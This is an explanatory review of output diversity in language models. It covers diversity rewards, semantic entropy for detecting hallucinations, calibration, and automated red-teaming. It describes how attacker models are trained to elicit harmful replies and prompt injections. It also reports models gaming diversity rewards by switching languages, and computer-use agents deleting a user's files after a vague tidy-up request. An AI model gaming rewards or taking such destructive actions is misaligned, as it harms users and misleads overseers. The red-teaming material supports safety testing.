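Rewarding a model for giving different answers can teach it to vary them in worthless ways. When Li and colleagues replaced their classifier with a count of four-word sequences, the maths model often produced new sequences by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was. The 4B model's average pass@1 was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

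Measures based on meaning can have the same problem, because irrelevant text is far from every sensible answer. Suppose a good but fairly common answer has a quality of 0.8 and a distinctness of 0.3, while an irrelevant answer has a quality of 0.2 and a distinctness of 1. Adding the two scores ranks the irrelevant answer higher, by 1.2 to 1.1. Multiplying them ranks the good answer higher, by 0.24 to 0.20, but if its distinctness fell to 0.2, the irrelevant answer would score higher again. A quality threshold of 0.5 would give the irrelevant answer no credit for being different.

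Tests of MoDA support the use of a threshold. A version with only the diversity reward gave the most varied answers and had the lowest accuracy. Adding quality and diversity together produced little variety when the diversity weight was low, and reduced accuracy in the numbered roles when that weight was high. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports that, even with the threshold, some runs needed a separate penalty for mixing languages.

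Milder forms of gaming can pass these checks. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets and says they don't need the reasoning. The original Llama model answers "Amazon" four times. After DARLING, it names Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a long explanation. The researchers count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ. MoDA's six answers to a request for a book that often appears in top book lists include *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. The model seems to have found a pattern for producing new titles, and not all of them obviously fit the request.

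### Use in deployed assistants

Researchers at Meta developed DARLING and Diverse Preference Optimization, researchers at Apple worked on the annotation method, and Sun and colleagues at Baidu developed the curiosity bonus. Their experiments used open models or small models trained for the purpose, and don't show whether any of the companies' products use these methods.

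## Using several answers to estimate uncertainty

When a language model doesn't know the answer to a question, it often gives a different answer each time it is asked. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking a model what the drug sotorasib targets. The model sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. They call answers that are both wrong and arbitrary confabulations. Disagreement among independently sampled answers can reveal uncertainty that a single answer may not show.

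### Semantic entropy step by step

Disagreement in wording doesn't matter here, so the method looks only at meaning. It has three steps:

1. Send the same question several times in separate contexts, usually about ten, with a temperature above zero.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" therefore form one group.
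3. Estimate the probability P(C) of each group C and compute the entropy over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) ln P(C)

The simplest estimate of P(C) is the group's share of the answers. Suppose ten answers split six, three and one.

| Group | Answers | Share | −share × ln(share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| B | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |

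The semantic entropy is 0.90 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0, and ten with different meanings would score 2.30. If the six answers in group A were all worded differently and a program counted each wording as a separate answer, the score would rise to 1.97, although the model's uncertainty about the answer would be unchanged.

When a service provides token probabilities, researchers can instead adjust each answer's probability for length, add up the probabilities in each group, and rescale the totals to sum to 1. Farquhar and colleagues found that counting the answers in each group worked about as well.

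Mistakes in grouping affect the uncertainty score. In one example, a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in two others. The grouping program treated these as different meanings, so the model looked uncertain even though its answers differed only in precision.

*The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) notes that entropy computed from answer counts is also biased when there are few samples. If a model is evenly split between two answers, its true entropy is 0.69 nats, but estimates from five draws average 0.58. A score of zero doesn't prove that the model always gives the same answer. A model that gives its most common answer 90% of the time will give it in all of ten draws about 35% of the time.

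### The first tests

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the method and tested it on OPT, a family of base models. When sampled ten times per question, the 30B model gave an average of 1.89 different answers to the trivia questions it got right and 3.89 to those it got wrong.

AUROC measures how well entropy separates right answers from wrong ones. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Semantic entropy scored 0.83 on the trivia questions and 0.77 on questions about a supplied passage. Counting the different answers scored 0.79 and 0.66.

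Farquhar and colleagues then tested chat and instruction-tuned models from three families on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy scored 0.79 on average, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true. All of these models had been through some post-training, so post-training doesn't always ruin the signal.

### Doubt about a fact or many good answers

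Answers also vary when a question has many good ones. A model that named all 50 US states equally often when asked for one would have a semantic entropy of 3.91 nats, and every answer would be correct. A model split evenly between Sydney and Canberra as the capital of Australia would score only 0.69, although half its answers would be wrong. The model that says California 95% of the time scores 0.21 because it usually repeats the same answer, not because it has greater knowledge of states.

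Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is variation in the outcome itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing information. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy doesn't separate the two. It measures doubt only when the question has one right answer, or when someone has checked that the competing answers can't all be right.

A model that writes a biography twice may open one version with the person's family and the other with their career without being uncertain about the facts. To avoid counting this difference as uncertainty, the researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Entropy over those answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was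 likely to be true. The same approach could work for other open-ended requests, because the answers usually still contain claims that are either true or false.

### Majority voting uses the same signal

Self-consistency, a method from 2022, takes a majority vote over several chains of reasoning. The share of draws that agree with the winning answer also serves as a confidence score. In the example with groups of six, three and one, the vote picks answer A with a confidence of 60%. Entropy also takes account of how the minority answers are spread. If the other four answers had all been different, the entropy would rise from 0.90 to 1.23, while the vote share would stay at 60%.

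When a model often repeats the same wrong answer, as Olmo 3 seems to have done on TruthfulQA, drawing more answers can make the vote less accurate. If a model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, a vote over five draws is wrong 68% of the time, and a vote over 101 draws about 98% of the time.

Using agreement to choose training data carries a similar risk. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) samples several solutions to questions without known answers. When the entropy is low, it keeps the majority answer, along with one line of reasoning that led to it, as a training example. This can supply useful examples with little human effort, but an error the model makes every time will pass the filter.

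### When a model repeats the same wrong answer

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has zero semantic entropy, just like a model that is always right. Farquhar and colleagues say their method isn't suited to these consistent errors. Post-training could make them more common by concentrating a model's answers.

Suppose a model's right answers never vary. If 20% of its wrong answers don't vary either, and all the others do, the AUROC is 0.90. If 60% of the wrong answers don't vary, the AUROC falls to 0.70. Narrowing doesn't harm the signal on questions where the model settles on the right answer, and can help by removing false alarms.

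Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, looked for this problem on TruthfulQA by drawing ten answers per question at temperature 1 and grouping them by how many pairs of adjacent characters they shared. The table gives the average number of groups on the first 200 questions, and the share of questions where all ten of the final model's answers fell into one group.

| Models | Base | After SFT | Final model | One group, final model |
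|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 9.26 | – | 3.58 | 28.5% |
| Mistral 7B and Zephyr | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Tülu 3 | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 | 0.5% |

Repetition was therefore common in the tuned Qwen3 model and rare in the other two. Liu attributes the collapse in Zephyr to DPO, but SFT and DPO each reduced the average number of groups by about the same amount. In the Llama family, this average rose slightly after the later stages.

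The figures also depend heavily on how answers are grouped and how long they can be. Shared characters are a poor guide to meaning. When Liu grouped the tuned Qwen3 model's answers with NLI classifiers, only 6% to 9% of the 200 questions had a single group. Across all 790 questions, 40% had a single group when answers were grouped by shared characters, and 79% did when they were grouped by embeddings. On 50 questions, raising the length limit from 40 to 200 tokens reduced the share with a single group from 32% to 8%, although the abstract reports 33.5% at 200 tokens on a larger set.

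Semantic entropy detected errors poorly in this study. Its AUROC was about 0.55 or lower with every way of grouping answers, compared with 0.60 for the average token entropy of one greedy answer. On questions with a single group, its AUROC was exactly 0.50 because the entropy was zero for all of them. But many errors on TruthfulQA are consistent across answers, and semantic entropy was not designed to catch these. The study compared base models by their number of groups, which doesn't show whether their disagreement predicts errors any better, so the low scores can't all be attributed to post-training.

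Token entropy did much better on GSM8K, with an AUROC of 0.72, but answer length alone scored 0.85 because the model tended to write more when it was wrong.

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example in which token entropy and repeated sampling disagree. Qwen 0.5B answered a multiple-choice question with "D" at a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. Their semantic entropy of 1.92 bits (1.33 nats) was high enough for the question to be passed to a larger model, which answered correctly. However, a model that gives "D" nearly all the probability is extremely unlikely to produce four different letters in five draws from the same distribution. The two measurements probably used different settings, so the example doesn't show that repeated sampling can detect uncertainty that token entropy misses.

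### Calibration after post-training

AUROC measures only how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. A score is calibrated if its values match how often the answers are right, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A model whose confidence is 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one has a perfect AUROC but is poorly calibrated, because none of its answers with 98% confidence are right.

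*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as evidence that calibration often gets worse after RLHF. In the paper's own tests of three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the confidence assigned to each meaning was often much too high at the fixed temperatures researchers usually choose, such as 0.5.

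They corrected this by fitting one temperature for each model, using questions with known answers, so that the token probabilities matched those answers better. Sampling at the fitted temperature improved both calibration and AUROC, and worked better than setting a separate temperature for every token. They suggest that the extra flexibility of per-token temperatures is wasted on filler words. These results show that some of the overconfidence comes from decoding and is easy to correct, but the experiments don't include the same models before post-training.

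Long reasoning makes token probabilities harder to use. *Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight Qwen and Gemma models on four sets of maths problems. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 39 percentage points when confidence came from the probability of the whole solution, adjusted for length, and 35 points when the model stated its confidence. The gap was also 39 points for a method that uses signals from the base model to correct its tuned version.

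The gap may be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers may have scored a more balanced mix of right and wrong solutions than the models normally produce. For Qwen2.5 7B, the gap in solution probability was almost the same on a test where the model was right 76% of the time as on one where it was right 13% of the time. If confidence is high on both tests, the gap should be much larger on the harder one.

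Li and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty about a question from uncertainty about one solution to it. Repeated sampling estimates uncertainty about the question by showing how much the answers vary. Someone with a single worked solution instead needs to know how likely it is that this particular reasoning led to a correct answer.

### Agreement and stated confidence in reasoning models

Another option, which takes less compute, is to ask the model how confident it is. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with the share of answers that agree, using three open reasoning models and 17 tasks. When they drew several answers, they averaged the stated confidence of those that matched the majority. They also tested a score that weighted agreement and stated confidence equally. The table gives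 the AUROC.

| Method | Draws | Maths | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement and stated confidence over two sampled answers did better than using either signal alone over eight. Agreement is coarse with only two answers, since they either match or don't. Stated confidence can separate questions within the matching and non-matching groups, and checking agreement can reveal cases where the model states high confidence in an answer it doesn't repeat.

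Agreement did worse on average, but with eight draws it did better on the AIME maths competition (0.90 against 0.82) and law (0.67 against 0.59), and slightly better on physics and engineering.

Longer reasoning seems to make agreement between answers a weaker guide to correctness. Del and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b on maths, physics and psychology with high and low reasoning effort, and compared the results at equal token budgets. Agreement was a much weaker guide with high effort, while stated confidence remained a strong one. This may be because a long chain of reasoning already rules out alternatives that would otherwise have appeared as different answers. The study measured vote share rather than semantic entropy, but most of its tasks were multiple-choice, where grouping answers by meaning is trivial.

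Sampling doesn't always give better probabilities than asking a model to state them. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) had pairs of model agents solve mazes when each could see only half of the map. The agents exchanged probabilities for the next move, either stated in one reply or calculated from ten sampled replies. GPT-4.1-mini solved more mazes with sampled probabilities than with stated ones, but the choice made little difference for GPT-5.4-nano. Except when all ten replies agreed, GPT-5.4-nano's sampled probabilities were highly overconfident, and its stated ones were better calibrated. The researchers suggest that more preference tuning may have made its replies more uniform, but they didn't test this. The comparison used only 30 mazes.

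They also trained a small network on 100 other mazes to correct the stated probabilities. The correction at least doubled the share of mazes that each of four models solved after four rounds of messages, and it needed only one reply per message. For GPT-5.4-nano, much of the gain came from the network learning that the correct move was nearly always down or right, so a correction fitted to one task may not transfer to another.

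### Why a list can't replace separate draws

Asking for ten different answers in one reply would take less compute than asking ten times, but the answers would no longer measure the model's uncertainty, because the instruction forces them to differ. A model that puts nearly all its probability on Paris as the capital of France can still list Paris, Lyon, Marseille and seven other cities when asked for ten different answers. Counting each answer once gives an entropy of 2.30 nats, the same as for a model that considers all ten cities equally likely.

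A list can still express doubt if the model gives each candidate a probability, as in verbalized sampling. It might give Paris 99% and the other cities almost nothing. The uncertainty estimate then depends on how accurate those probabilities are, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) reviews earlier work in which GPT-4 was better calibrated on two question sets, but worse on a third, when it gave four candidates with probabilities instead of one. Another study in the review found that the candidates' probabilities often added up to more than 100%.

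In Jhang's own experiment, models read a short description and judged how likely a statement about it was, before and after learning a new fact. They gave either a single percentage or five possible percentages with weights, which Jhang combined into a weighted average. In all 15 model configurations, the weighted version reduced the share of answers at the extremes of the scale, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. Less extreme estimates leave room for later evidence to change them, but in most configurations the weighted estimates moved less in the right direction after the new fact. The data contain no true probabilities, so they can't show whether the less extreme answers were more accurate.

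### What temperature does to the estimate

Temperature changes how much a model's sampled answers disagree without changing what the model has learned. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives a wrong one-token answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time.

| Temperature | Wrong answer | Entropy | Chance that ten draws all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0.69 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 60% | 0.67 | 0.6% |
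| 0.5 | 69% | 0.62 | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 0.36 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.09 | 84% |

At temperature 0.1, the model looks almost certain of a wrong answer that it prefers only slightly. Real tests show the same tendency. Liu tested 50 TruthfulQA questions and found that the share whose answers all formed one group fell from 62% at temperature 0.3 to 38% at 1.5. *HACK* (2025) found that Mistral models gave false answers with certainty more often at 0.5 than at 1.

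Studies disagree on which temperature detects errors best. Kuhn and colleagues got their highest AUROC at a temperature of 0.5, where the base model's answers were varied enough to reveal uncertainty but still fairly accurate. In *Inv-Entropy* (2025), semantic entropy improved with each increase in temperature on all three measures, and one score rose from 0.55 at temperature 0.3 to 0.77 at temperature 1.4. On that measure, the paper's own method beat semantic entropy by 0.22 at the lowest temperature but by only 0.02 at the highest, so a comparison at a single temperature can greatly understate how well semantic entropy can perform.

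*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) warns that high temperatures add noise unrelated to a model's uncertainty, but its results don't show a clear best temperature. Chains of reasoning whose entropy moved steadily in one direction were more accurate than the rest by 23, 17, 22 and 14 percentage points at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) uses a toy model to show that raising the temperature can even reduce the entropy when answers are longer than one token. Suppose one opening has a 60% probability and leads to ten equally likely answers, while another has a 40% probability and leads to a single answer. The entropy over whole answers is 2.39 nats at temperature 0.2 but 2.05 at temperature 1, because the opening with only one answer is more likely at the higher temperature.

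Token entropy calculated from reported probabilities may not change with the temperature setting. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) notes that OpenAI's interface and the vLLM software typically report token probabilities for temperature 1, whatever temperature the user chose for sampling. Someone who samples answers at 0.3 and combines them with the reported probabilities is therefore mixing two distributions.

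## Using varied prompts and repeated answers in red-teaming

Red-teaming is the search for harmful or faulty behaviour before other people run into it. It can miss a failure because nobody tried the prompt that triggers it, or because someone tried that prompt once and happened to get a good answer. Red-teamers therefore need to vary their prompts and sample several independent answers to each one.

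### How many draws a rare failure takes

If a prompt leads to a failure with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent draws is

1 − (1 − p)^n

This is the pass@k formula with failures counted in place of correct answers. For a failure with a probability of 0.001, it gives these results:

| Draws | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
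| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

A single greedy answer will usually miss a rare failure, and repeating it hardly helps. Sampling at a lower temperature than users get also makes the failure harder to find. If the failure depends on a choice between two tokens, and the harmful one has a one in a thousand chance at temperature 1, that chance drops to about one in a million at temperature 0.5.

If no failure appears in n draws, the failure rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, so that (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n, this gives

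p ≈ 3 / n

If a thousand sampled answers to a prompt contain no failures, this rules out failure rates above roughly 0.3%, but not a rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, a prompt that users sent a million times a day would produce 3,000 failures a day.

The limit applies only to the prompt and settings in the test. If a tester picks 1,000 prompts at random from real use and generates one answer to each, the same arithmetic gives an upper limit on the average failure rate across that use. A list of prompts written to be as different as possible can't give this limit, because it contains far more unusual requests than real use does.

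### Forecasting failures from a small test

A developer can't test a model on as many queries as its users will send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict from a small test how bad the worst queries in a much larger set will be. They call the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. If each of n queries gets one answer, the chance of at least one failure is

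1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Much of this risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, and a small test may contain none of them. The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to the score −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it.
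4. Extend the line to rarer queries and convert the scores back to probabilities.

Suppose the worst query in 100 fails once in 100 million answers, and the worst in 1,000 fails once in 10,000. The tenfold increase in queries has halved the exponent of the failure rate, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴. If each further tenfold increase halves it again, the worst query in 10,000 would fail 1% of the time and the worst in 100,000 would fail 10% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly find no failures.

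The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, the figure was 72%. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time.

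Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The researchers could calculate that probability without sampling, but it excludes other wordings that give the same information. In a smaller test, they drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku, at least a million answers in total, and searched them for key terms. The forecasts were still fairly accurate, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted when the worst query would fail in more than half its draws. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a more targeted way to estimate small probabilities by sampling adaptively among a model's internal activations, and suggests using the results as inputs to these forecasts.

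The forecasts assume that future queries will resemble the test queries. An attacker who changes tactics in response to the model breaks that assumption, so testers also have to look for kinds of prompt that nobody has tried.

### Why a trained attacker repeats itself

In automated red-teaming, one language model (the attacker) writes test prompts for another (the target). Without further training, an instruction-following attacker writes varied prompts, but few of them work. Reinforcement learning makes the prompts effective but similar. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) explains that training reinforces the first few prompts that succeed and gives the attacker no reason to look for others. Chat models trained with rewards lose variety in the same way.

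A stronger KL penalty made their attacker's prompts more varied but less effective. Training at a temperature of 2.0 also added some variety, though much less than their own method did at 0.7. That method adds a bonus for randomness and two rewards for novelty, one for word sequences that differ from those in all earlier test prompts and one for embeddings that differ from theirs. The novelty rewards for a prompt therefore shrink each time the attacker repeats it. The randomness bonus doesn't depend on earlier prompts, and by itself it added little variety.

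With these rewards, an attacker model with only 137 million parameters found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama 2 7B Chat, according to an automatic classifier. An earlier test with a fixed set of prompts had found none. But the four examples in the main paper are harmless questions with confused refusals, including one that denies college football is a real activity. So at least some of the 196 are probably classifier mistakes, and a novelty reward can lead an attacker to collect many different mistakes of this kind.

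### Choosing the goals before training the attacker

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) divides red-teaming into two stages. A language model first writes a large, varied set of goals, each with its own test of success. An attacker model then learns to write prompts for those goals. It makes several attempts at each goal and sees its earlier ones, so the attempts form a list rather than a set of independent draws. It gets a higher reward for an attempt that differs from the earlier ones. One version removes the part of each attempt's embedding that reflects the goal, so that only differences in style or tactics count.

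The researchers compared several attackers on GPT-4 Turbo. The diversity scores come from embeddings, and higher scores mean more variety.

| Attacker | Diversity | Diversity of style | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Novelty rewards from Hong and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Varied goals, one attempt | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
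| Varied goals, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Varied goals, several attempts, style only | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

Setting varied goals recovered some of the variety but modestly lowered the success rate. An attack counted as successful if a general moderation program flagged the target's reply. When the researchers checked whether the reply met the specific goal, the success rate was 15% for the one-attempt version and 3% for the versions with several attempts. The attackers had mostly learned to set off the moderation program regardless of their goals. In a separate test where the goal-specific check was the only measure of success, the versions with several attempts succeeded 35% to 42% of the time. A varied list of goals therefore doesn't guarantee varied failures unless the reward depends on meeting each goal.

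### Searching a grid of categories

*Rainbow Teaming*, by Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), avoids training an attacker. It fills a grid whose rows and columns are ten categories of risk and ten styles of attack. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination. At every step, the program does the following:

1. It picks an existing prompt at random, and a different cell to improve, with a preference for cells whose prompts work poorly.
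2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's category and style.
3. The target answers the new prompt.
4. Another language model compares that answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt, and the prompt that drew the more harmful answer stays.

The grid holds one prompt for each of 100 combinations. After 2,000 steps, about 92% of these prompts succeeded against Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, and 98% succeeded against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Versions of the method that worked on each combination separately, or wrote every prompt from scratch, did worse, so adapting a prompt from one category to another seems to help.

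The grid prevents the search from settling on one kind of test, but it can cover only categories that someone has listed. It also shows little about how many different weaknesses a cell contains. *RainbowPlus* (2025) addresses the second problem by letting each cell hold every prompt that passes a quality threshold.

For a separate set of harmful requests, Samvelyan and colleagues sampled four answers to each prompt and counted the prompt as successful if any of them was harmful. Under this rule, a prompt that produces a harmful answer 10% of the time has a 34% chance of counting as a success. Success rates therefore aren't directly comparable between studies that sample different numbers of answers per prompt.

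### Newer attackers and the same problem

Later work has changed what an attacker learns and how many opponents it faces. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) reconsiders how to define diversity and questions earlier methods' reliance on a single attacker. *Active Attacks* (2025) reports that earlier trained attackers, even those rewarded for novelty, ended up in a single hazard category. Its own attacker moved from easy targets to harder ones and found working prompts in 6 of 11 categories.

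*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) trains the attacker to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, which is also the goal of inverse probability scaling. A kind of attack that can be worded in more ways still makes up a larger share of the prompts.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) added a reward for attacks that differed from a reference set. This slightly lowered the attacker's success on the kinds of test used in training but raised it on other kinds, so variety may help an attacker adapt to new tests. With some settings, the added reward made training collapse, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

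In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that the attacker's variety tended to collapse when they trained the attacker and target together with GRPO, even though the target learns to resist whatever the attacker repeats. Two recent techniques for preventing this kind of collapse did not fix it.

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured the loss of prompt diversity in three training runs that rewarded only success. After 24 updates to the attacker, the embedding distance between prompts with the same goal had fallen by 37% to 39%, while success on the first attempt had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Prompts also became longer during training, and longer prompts tend to score as more alike. Among prompts of similar length, the distance fell by 28% to 32%.

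The mix of attack types also changed, with one of seven attack families growing from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% late in training. By the last update, its share was 79% in one run but only 32% in another, so the runs did not all narrow in the same way. An embedding model assigned the family labels, and no one checked them. Tava also stopped training after seeing intermediate results, which can make the statistics look stronger than they are. The experiment had no comparison run against a fixed target, so it can't show how much of the narrowing came from training the two models together.

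OpenAI met the same problem while training GPT-Red, a model that looks for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that another model reads. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that early versions trained against a single defending model often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. To remedy this, they trained against many defenders with different strengths, so that no single attack would work on all of them.

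Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders and found that attacks on one didn't always work on the others. This shows that the attacker adapts to its opponent, but an attacker that used only one method against each defender would produce the same result. They also report strong variety among attempts in the same test environment, but they judged this by reading examples and don't give a measurement.

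### Verbalized sampling for test cases

Most of the research above concerns deliberate attacks, but a model can also do harm when a user asks for something ordinary. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in computer-use agents, models that operate a computer for a user. In one kind of failure, the agent responds to a vague request to tidy up by deleting the user's original files. Their system, AutoElicit, makes small changes to harmless instructions, runs the agent, and revises the instructions based on what the agent did.

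To get varied starting points, AutoElicit uses verbalized sampling, in which a model lists several candidates with a probability for each. The researchers compared this with repeating the same prompt in separate requests, using four models and six set sizes from 5 to 50 candidates. A lower self-BLEU means less repeated wording, and a higher strategy entropy means the candidates are spread more evenly over different ways of inducing a failure.

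| Model writing the test cases | Self-BLEU, verbalized | Self-BLEU, separate | Strategy entropy, verbalized | Strategy entropy, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.258 | 0.473 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| GPT-5 | 0.472 | 0.563 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.391 | 0.431 | 1.14 | 0.77 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.325 | 0.539 | 1.84 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.362 | 0.502 | 1.36 | 0.93 |

Verbalized sampling made the wording more varied for every model and the strategies more varied for all but GPT-5. Asking for a plain list, without probabilities, produced most of the gain in creative writing but was not tested here, so the stated probabilities may have contributed little.

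The comparison also measured only how varied the starting points were, not whether they led to more kinds of harm. Between 69% and 86% of the successful cases needed revision after the first version, and those revisions could have made the cases more or less varied. With the full system, up to 72.5% of the starting points for operating-system tasks led to harmful behaviour by Claude 4.5 Haiku, but the researchers did not repeat that test without verbalized sampling.

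The study also shows why the number of repeats matters. To make sure that the changed wording caused the harm, the researchers ran each original task five times per agent and kept only tasks with no harmful runs. But a task that causes no harm in five runs could still have a rate of harm as high as 45%, at 95% confidence, so the original wording might eventually have produced some of the same behaviour. (The 3/n rule is too rough for so few runs.) The researchers later tried 117 successful instructions on other agents, three times each, and 35% to 54% caused harm at least once, depending on the agent. The share that can cause harm is probably higher, because an instruction that causes harm in 10% of runs would cause none in three runs 73% of the time.

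### When the target's answers have collapsed

If post-training has made the target's answers nearly identical, repeating a prompt will produce fewer unexpected answers, and whether the target fails will depend more on the exact prompt. For example, two models might each fail in 0.1% of answers on average, but one fails 0.1% of the time on every prompt, while the other always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest. The table shows the chance of finding at least one failure in 1,000 sampled answers if the tester picks prompts at random from a very large pool.

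| Use of 1,000 draws | Failures spread over all prompts | Failures on one prompt in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, 1,000 draws | 63% | 0.1% |
| 100 prompts, 10 draws each | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 prompts, one draw each | 63% | 63% |

When the goal is to find a first failure, sampling one answer to each of many random prompts is never worse than sampling several answers to each of fewer prompts. Repeated sampling is still necessary to measure how often a particular prompt produces a failure. With the second model, though, a thousand clean answers to one prompt are hardly more informative than one.

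The red-teaming studies above don't measure whether post-training moves models from the first pattern towards the second. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced variety among answers to the same prompt more than among answers to different prompts, which fits such a shift, but they studied ordinary tasks, not failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues tested two tuned models and their base models, but they mainly report how accurate their forecasts were, not how failures were distributed before and after tuning.

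Their results show that tuned models aren't at the second extreme. Many queries had small elicitation probabilities above 0, and some that usually drew a refusal occasionally produced harmful instructions. A direct test would estimate these probabilities for the same prompts before and after each training stage and check whether they move towards 0 or 1. It would also need to account for changes in the average failure rate, since safety training can push most of the probabilities towards 0 without making the model's answers less varied.
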